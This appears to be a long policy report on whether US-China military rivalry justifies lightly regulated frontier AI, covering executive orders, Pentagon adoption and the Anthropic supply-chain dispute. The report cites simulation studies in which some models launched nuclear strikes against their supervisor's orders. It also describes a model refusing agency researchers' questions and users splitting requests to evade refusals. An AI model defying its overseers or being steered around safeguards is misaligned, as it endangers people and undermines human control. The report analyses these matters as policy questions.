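# Military Competition and the Alternatives to an Unregulated AI Race

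## How commercial AI became part of military rivalry

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of the military rivalry between the United States and China, although private companies build most of it and sell it mainly to civilians. The US military wants AI for battle planning, intelligence, simulation and office work, and it buys from the same companies that offer chatbots to the public. This overlap is the source of the race argument, the claim that military rivalry justifies fast, lightly regulated commercial AI development. American officials and technology executives have used this argument against proposed rules on AI safety, competition and privacy.

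### Frontier models and their makers

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to an input. The developer starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them repeatedly, first until the model predicts text and other data well, then until it performs tasks such as writing software or following instructions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

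All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Regulators measure it in arithmetic operations. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any cluster of linked machines in one data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

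Few companies can pay for training on this scale. Those that do are called frontier developers, and the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

### One model for a shop, a hacker and an army

A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends. Trucks and satellites are dual-use too, but the overlap is unusually complete for frontier models because developers sell general skill. For example, a shop's programmer can use a model to find and fix a security flaw in the checkout page, a thief can use it to find the same flaw and steal card numbers, and a military cyber unit can use it to break into an enemy's supply system. The model does the same work in all three cases until it finds the flaw. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they close abusers' accounts, but users can hide the purpose of a request or split the task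 into parts that look harmless.

*Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026), an essay by an international relations scholar, recounts a report that Anthropic issued on September 10, 2026. The company had found foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, using its model Claude for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Five of the report's case studies involved work that could support biological weapons. The US military, by contrast, is an intended customer. In a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth backed GenAI.mil, a project to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading American models at every classification level.

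Nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, came out of the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program that the US government funded, staffed and guarded. The government was the only customer and could decide who learned what, and commercial power stations came afterwards. Frontier models, by contrast, are built by companies that raise private money and release them to the public before the military catches up. Under Hegseth's memorandum, a main criterion for buying AI is whether the vendor's latest models can reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

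*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that AI models are easier targets for spies than nuclear secrets, because the models are in networked data centers owned by private companies, while nuclear secrets are in classified government facilities. A rule that Congress or a state writes for a commercial product now also applies to a military supplier, so the race argument can be used against ordinary regulation.

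### US policy up to September 2026

The argument that restricting American technology companies would help China is older than today's AI models. In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the argument, recounts this episode in a history that traces the idea up to 2023, from scattered industry talking points to official bodies such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. The commission's leaders, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, founded a private successor with the same goals in 2021. By then, according to the institute, AI companies had acquired the standing of "strategic national assets".

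Biden's 2023 order partly worked against this trend. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, to require reports from companies training models above the compute threshold. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to learn what harm it could do. The order did not require them to get permission to train or release models.

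President Trump revoked that order as one of his first acts on returning to office. On January 23, 2025, he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered this policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

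The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race". In his opening statement, Trump called unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the first, the administration proposed removing regulations that it believed slowed developers.

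The federal government could remove its own rules by order, but state laws were harder to remove. A ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws passed the House in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). On December 11, 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order cancels no state law by itself (Baker Botts, 2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A later House bill would have overridden some state rules, but one of its sponsors is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive. None of these attempts has become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase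 State AI* (2026). They have still had effects. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 described the change in warfare as a race fueled by commercial innovation and ordered the department to become "AI-first". Its seven "Pace-Setting Projects" cover swarms of AI-enabled weapons, AI agents for battle management, simulation, intelligence and office work, with a first demonstration due within six months. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its operators intend.

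In June 2026 the Trump administration moved briefly toward more oversight. Trump was due to sign an order on government review of new models on May 21, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. The order he signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Participation is voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which are legal limits on what may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. The company considered the problem narrow but shut the models off for every customer,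 as Greenberg Traurig reported. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they shared his concerns. Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but named none. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes both statements. At the United Nations on September 22, he again called AI safety warnings a hoax and said he would not "stifle growth". He added that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if needed,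 according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026).

### What "unregulated" means in practice

Every frontier developer is subject to some laws, so the word "unregulated" needs care. But the United States has no general federal law that a developer must satisfy before training or releasing a frontier model. This report separates five kinds of rule because their status differs widely.

Rules on training govern whether and how a company may build a model. They might require it to report a large training run, get a license for it, or stay under a compute limit. Biden's reporting requirement was the nearest federal example, but it is no longer in force. The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold and applies to developers training models above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. Some states have acted in the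 meantime. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before training.

Federal rules on when a finished model may reach customers, and after what tests, are mostly voluntary. Under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing. A federal testing center, CAISI, also examines models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In the Fable episode, however, a binding directive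 kept a commercial product off the market for nearly three weeks. Commerce withdrew the directive after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI, after talks with officials, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. The government can therefore stop a release, but it has no standing procedure that every release must pass.

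Security rules would specify how well a company must protect its model weights and internal systems from thieves and spies. Biden's order required developers to report their protections, and the June 2026 order makes protection against theft a goal of US policy, but neither order set a security standard for developers to meet.

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. They apply to AI developers because ordinary product-liability and negligence law has no exemption for AI. In September, David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told AI company leaders that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. How courts will apply these doctrines to a model that acts partly on its own is still largely unsettled.

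Legal limits on military use of AI models come from the law of war and US statutes, which bind the military far more than the company that supplied the software. Developers had added their own limits through usage policies, the terms that customers must accept. Hegseth sought to remove those limits in a memorandum that called for models without usage restrictions on lawful military applications and gave procurement officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Federal pressure on developers is strong in this one area, and it pushes them to permit more military uses.

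### China's position

China also relies on companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to develop frontier AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by The Conversation, puts Chinese computing power at about a tenth of the American total, although China has the advantage in generating electricity. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger, often American, model. The Chinese government imposed its first major AI rules in 2021 and has taken tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. The AI Now Institute reports that some scholars read the antitrust action as the state reasserting control over private industry. Strict rules do not guarantee strict enforcement, and Beijing also wants rapid progress. Xi Jinping has been enthusiastic about AI while calling for strong regulation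 and oversight. On September 23, 2026, the day after Trump's speech, China's ambassador Fu Cong asked the UN Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework" for AI.

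## The argument for speed and few rules

American supporters of speed doubt that Beijing would hold back its own developers, whatever its diplomats propose at the United Nations. That doubt is one part of a longer argument. In its strongest form, the race argument has five premises:

1. A lead in AI gives a country a military advantage.
2. That advantage comes from commercial frontier models.
3. Regulation slows the companies that build those models by enough to matter.
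4. The rival will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
5. Falling behind would be worse than the extra risk of accidents that comes with speed.

### Who defends each premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the most ambitious claim about military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people, would dominate every country without it. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could make decades of progress on weapons in a few years. He compares this advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000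 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leading country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

The belief that commercial companies will supply this power is behind Hegseth's demand for the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. It also shaped the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or beats people in every kind of thinking. The program would give multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a defense rating would give it priority for supplies.

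House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead. In March 2026 he said that America would win if government "resists the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. In September, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, he said that a moratorium would give China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But a moratorium is the most extreme rule available, and its effects are a poor guide to those of a safety test that takes a few weeks.

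An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, suggests that strict rules would drive talent and investment abroad. It compares the United States with nineteenth-century China, which resisted railroads and factories and later lost territory to stronger powers. Aschenbrenner writes that American power projects can spend a decade in environmental review and permitting, while China has added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. This is a good argument for faster permits, but not against safety rules for models, since a country could speed up permitting while tightening those rules.

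Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders grasp what AGI would mean for national power. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly restarted its program could overtake everyone else. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025).

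Chinese commentators suspect Americans of the same thing. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes a telecom expert who predicts that American companies will ask others to slow down while they keep going themselves.

Hegseth made the claim about accidents most bluntly when he wrote that the risks of moving slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. In a January speech, he also called barriers in testing and evaluation "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. However, he was discussing how the military adopts AI, not what laws should bind the companies that develop it.

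Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has applied the claim to AI as a whole. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of the technology, above safety or job losses, Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. His answer addresses who should own an AI that its owner can control, but not the problem of an AI that neither government can control.

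Most advocates of speed accept more regulation than their slogans suggest. Johnson rejected a moratorium but endorsed independent auditors and transparency in the same remarks. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he also told interviewers some guardrails were necessary, though he thought Congress less qualified than the companies to design them. Bessent told a House committee that the administration wanted an "optimal growth rate" that accounts for both innovation and security. He objected to rules partly because he thought the largest labs would shape them to shut out competitors, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration's June 2026 directives as a step back from the free hand it first gave companies.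 The disagreement is therefore about how much a given rule slows development and how much it improves safety.

### Why a rival is not enough

The first four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. Even if there is a rival and rules slow development, the benefits of speed may not outweigh its downsides. Mateusz, who studied the question at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The first is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The second is that it would be good for the United States to get there first. The third is that the country can do so soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that racing is its best option even after rivals react.

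Only the last claim supports a race, and it compares racing with the United States' other options. Comparing the United States with China at the end of the race is not enough, because the winner could be stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

A simple condition makes the comparison explicit. Speed is better only if:

**(fall in the chance of losing) × (cost of losing) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe)**

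Here "losing" means that the rival gains lasting power over the United States, and "catastrophe" means a disaster for everyone, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. The following numbers are invented to show how the condition works. Suppose a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, losing does 50, and moving fast adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The expected harm from that extra risk is 3% of 100, or 3 units.

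Speed is worth it only if it cuts the chance of losing by more than 6 points. A 5-point cut brings a benefit of 5% of 50, or 2.5 units, which is too little, while a 10-point cut brings 5 units, which is enough.

The result depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If losing were a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, speed would have to cut the chance of losing by more than 30 percentage points. If the two were equally bad, it would have to cut that chance by more than 3 points. The second case is close to Bessent's view that nothing else would matter, but even then supporters of speed would still have to show that it prevents more losses than it causes catastrophes.

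People who take superintelligence seriously disagree widely about how bad it would be for a dictator to control it. Aschenbrenner fears that such a dictator could rule forever, because obedient robot soldiers and police would end the threat of coups and uprisings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this power would remove much of a ruler's motive for repression. He says Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with superintelligence. He adds that there would be so much wealth that any leader who wasn't a sadist could afford to let people live well. Alexander's view requires a lot of trust in people with unlimited power, because rulers have also persecuted people for reasons other than fear, and great wealth would not remove those reasons.

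The calculation so far assumes that only American developers can cause the catastrophe. A Chinese developer that races could also cause one, and Americans would still suffer from it. If China's program carries the same risk whatever the United States does, that risk makes little difference to the comparison, because an American slowdown would not reduce it. If American policy does affect the Chinese risk, the comparison can shift toward either racing or slowing down.

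The best safety argument for racing is that an American slowdown could let a less careful China reach dangerous systems first. Suppose this would add 2 points to the chance of a Chinese catastrophe. Speed then adds 3 points of risk at home but prevents 2 in China, for a net increase of 1. The break-even gain falls from 6 points to 2, so the 5-point gain that was too small before is now enough.

Suppose instead that China responds to American speed by cutting corners too, which adds 2 points of risk. Speed then adds 5 points of risk in total, and a 10-point gain only breaks even. The gain would probably also shrink, since China is harder to beat if it speeds up.

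The argument for speed therefore requires not only that China will not slow down, but also that its pace and care depend little on what the United States does. Arbel and Tokson think both do depend on US actions because of a security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive measures as a threat and responds in kind. Mateusz likewise warns that a crash program could start the race it was meant to win, and cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the US-China commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

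### Does the race have a finish line?

Losing is very costly only if a country can win for good. Otherwise the country behind can catch up, and losing means some months or years with weaker AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that the comparison with a race hides the difference between a permanent win and a temporary lead. The space race ended when someone planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI has no such clear end. New weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and software is easier to copy than hardware. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see that the approach could succeed, and China's DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

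Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed in few hands for decades because they depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that people learn only by practice. They think AI methods spread more easily, through papers, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

Alexander makes a similar point with older technologies. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but electricity, cars and computers did not give their countries lasting control over others, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would still have AI, though somewhat worse. Aschenbrenner rejects this comparison. He agrees that a country can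 fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks nothing could make up for a lack of superintelligence.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, turns the doubt about lasting leads into a broader case against deregulation. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether giving up oversight serves it. He finds that the belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. The second and third closely match premises of the race argument. The first is an extra condition that slogans about winning leave out.

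Abiri rejects all three. He disputes that leads last by citing results from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. These figures show that ordinary chatbots converged quickly, but users' votes are a poor measure of skill at hacking or weapons design.

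He argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules in older industries, which is weak evidence about AI. He also expects deregulation to harm security, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then by spreading the means to build biological weapons, and finally by pushing developers into deploying AI they cannot control.

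Abiri's title refers to a cycle in which each country treats the other's lack of rules as a reason to drop its own. He sees signs of it in China too, where the 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept political censorship and security assessments. He acknowledges that the evidence for China's motives is indirect, because its officials debate policy in private.

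Abiri attacks the doctrine that every extra month of speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. A supporter of speed need not go that far and could accept rules that prevent large risks while causing little delay. Abiri grants that accepting more risk for speed might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, so his case depends on whether a temporary lead could settle the contest.

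### How self-improvement could create a finish line

Supporters of speed reply that a short lead could become a large military advantage through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build stronger AI models, which then do the same. Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable, which might be enough for the leader to disable the follower's military. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in such a period.

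Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would stay so fast. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI would still need chips, factories and electricity. Once the leader's growth slowed, the follower would go through the same fast phase and close the gap. But this would not help the follower if the leader had already acted on its lead. They see only three ways to make a temporary lead permanent: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They want politicians who talk of winning the race to say whether they mean any of these.

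Aschenbrenner would have the United States use a winning lead to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would agree to common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China would accept because it would know it could not win. This is gentler than conquest, but the offer works only because of the military threat behind it.

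Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would let a country impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. An AI could also become capable of wrecking civilization before it could give one country a clean victory.

Alexander's main objection is that self-improvement also makes accidents more likely. If AI improved itself overnight from slightly above human level to something almost unimaginably stronger, nobody would have time to test one version before the next replaced it. He accuses some supporters of speed of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a race for world power when discussing regulation. In the break-even condition, a finish line makes losing worse, but the self-improvement that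 creates it also makes catastrophe more likely.

Aschenbrenner accepts this danger and uses it to argue for a lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period to make its systems safe, but with only two months it would have no time to spare. A lead helps only if someone uses it to slow down, and under Johnson's policy of self-regulation, that decision would fall to whichever company was ahead. That company could lose its place to an American competitor if it stopped for six months. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs either an agreement among the companies or a government with the power to make them all stop.

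## How commercial AI becomes military capability

Before the armed forces can use a newly released commercial AI model, they must buy it, approve its security, connect it to classified data, link it to sensors and weapons, test it, train people to use it and adapt their doctrine, meaning their standard methods of fighting. A newer model helps with some of these steps but makes testing harder. Despite these steps, the first two premises of the race argument, that a lead in AI gives a country a military advantage and that this advantage comes from commercial frontier models, imply that the military depends on a company's newest model. If it does not, it loses nothing when that company slows down.

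### From public release to military use

The military can buy commercial AI quickly. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to bring AI to its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). One of the eight, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). When purchases stall, it is usually because the two sides disagree over terms, which a better model does not resolve.

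Security approval takes longer. The Pentagon launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other companies' models would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, almost nine months after the platform opened (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The approval covered only sensitive unclassified data.

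Comparing this with Hegseth's 30-day target is a little unfair, because these were new suppliers, and updates from an approved supplier should go faster. But much of the review concerns where the data go and who can access them, and making a model more capable does not settle either issue. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth tried to shorten the process by having offices accept one another's security approvals. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to report monthly on how fast the main projects were deploying AI.

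Even an approved model can't use the military's own information, such as intelligence reports and maintenance records, until someone gives it access. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data. An office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must now justify the refusal within seven days. Secrecy is part of the obstacle, but it has a purpose, since a spy who breaks into a well-connected system can steal more. A better model might help manage secret information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began a trial of AI for managing classified information in October, after a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction".

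In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described how missing connections slowed work on government systems. Work that took four hours on those systems took the official 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, run agents the official had built, or work inside the official's inbox. The times are one person's estimate, but a smarter chatbot with the same restrictions would not remove these obstacles.

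Links to sensors and weapons are harder still. The Pentagon's long-running CJADC2 program aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies, using AI mainly to make sense of incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Congress's audit office advised the Pentagon to create a framework for guiding the program's investments and measuring its progress. A newer model may interpret a radar's data better, but it cannot give an old radar the ability to share that data. To address this, Hegseth required modular designs, so that another company can replace one component without the original contractor's help.

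Each new model adds to the work of testing, because results for one version may not hold for the next. If a full test takes 90 days and the supplier releases a new model every 60, the military must use either an outdated model or one it has not finished testing.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that current safety methods cannot guarantee reliable behavior from frontier models in military settings. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem, which shows that a more capable model is not automatically safer. Both studies used simulations and models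 that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would fail in a real command post.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so Congress can protect a testing requirement by writing it into law. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees' versions of the 2026 defense bill both called for teams to manage, oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

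Users also need practice. Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, because using AI is "a different skill". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that people in war zones learn things they would not learn from open AI channels, such as how to evade countermeasures and fit a technology into existing tactics.

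To change doctrine, Hegseth ordered every service chief and combatant commander to name an AI lead within 30 days. Exercises that make no serious use of AI now face a funding review. The prospect of a review gives officers a reason to include AI, but may also encourage them to add it where it does not help.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks, mostly through Maven, a military data and targeting system from the software company Palantir. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while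 the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Governments are still negotiating international rules on fully autonomous weapons.

Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to Boeing selling airplanes and then telling the military whom it could shoot at. The Pentagon also told a court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This concern is serious because commanders must know in advance what their equipment will do.

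Anthropic also argued, in a public statement by Amodei in February 2026, that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An "any lawful use" clause gives little protection where the law has gaps. But Anthropic's approach would let a private company set limits on military operations that Congress had not set.

On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring it from the Pentagon's supply chain. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it defines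 supply chain risk more broadly and, in the majority's reading, does not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling.

By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending the Pentagon's own decision, so his account is weak evidence about quality. If he is right, competing models can replace one another and a single company's lead matters little to the military. If he is wrong, the Pentagon accepted weaker models to keep control over their use. Either way, it gave up access to a leading developer's models for much longer than the 30-day review in Trump's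 June order.

### Why adoption can matter more than invention

Several scholars of military technology argue that a country gains more from using an invention well than from having it first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this case in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), arguing that an innovation spreads according to how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. One of his main examples is the aircraft carrier. Britain pioneered carriers during the First World War, but the United States and Japan had stronger carrier forces by the Second. For most of the interwar period, Britain's air force controlled its naval aircraft, and many admirals saw planes mainly as support for battleships. Rivals could copy the ship, but they still had to learn to launch large air attacks and build a fleet around carriers.

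In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, most benefit the country that adopts them most widely. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools through more industries, trained many ordinary engineers to use them, and became the leading economy. His evidence is about economies over decades, so it applies only indirectly to a military contest over months.

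Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals rapidly expand their forces in response to each other. He noted that AI was a very small part of military spending, though this argument is weaker now that spending on it has grown. He also considered AI a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still warned that competition could tempt militaries to field AI before testing it properly.

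Even some supporters of speed have complained mainly about slow adoption of AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that delay would leave Americans with "20th century tools" against a modern enemy, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts. The commission was referring to the government's slowness in using AI.

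If adoption is the bottleneck, a short safety review may not delay military use. Suppose a model takes nine months to pass from public release to military use, and a 30-day safety check runs alongside the security approval. If the approval takes longer than 30 days, the check adds no delay. But if the check must come before public release and the Pentagon meets its own 30-day target, the wait doubles from 30 days to 60.

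The historical cases have an important weakness as a guide to AI, because AI can help a military adopt it in ways that Britain's carriers could not. AI agents can write software that connects databases, prepare documents for security reviews and coach new users. The billions of automated engineers Aschenbrenner describes would do far more, but they would still need factories to build equipment, and commanders would still need evidence that the results were safe to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility of very fast progress seriously, but also cites Scharre and the political scientist James Fearon for the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and integration.

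### Targeting: Maven and the Minab school

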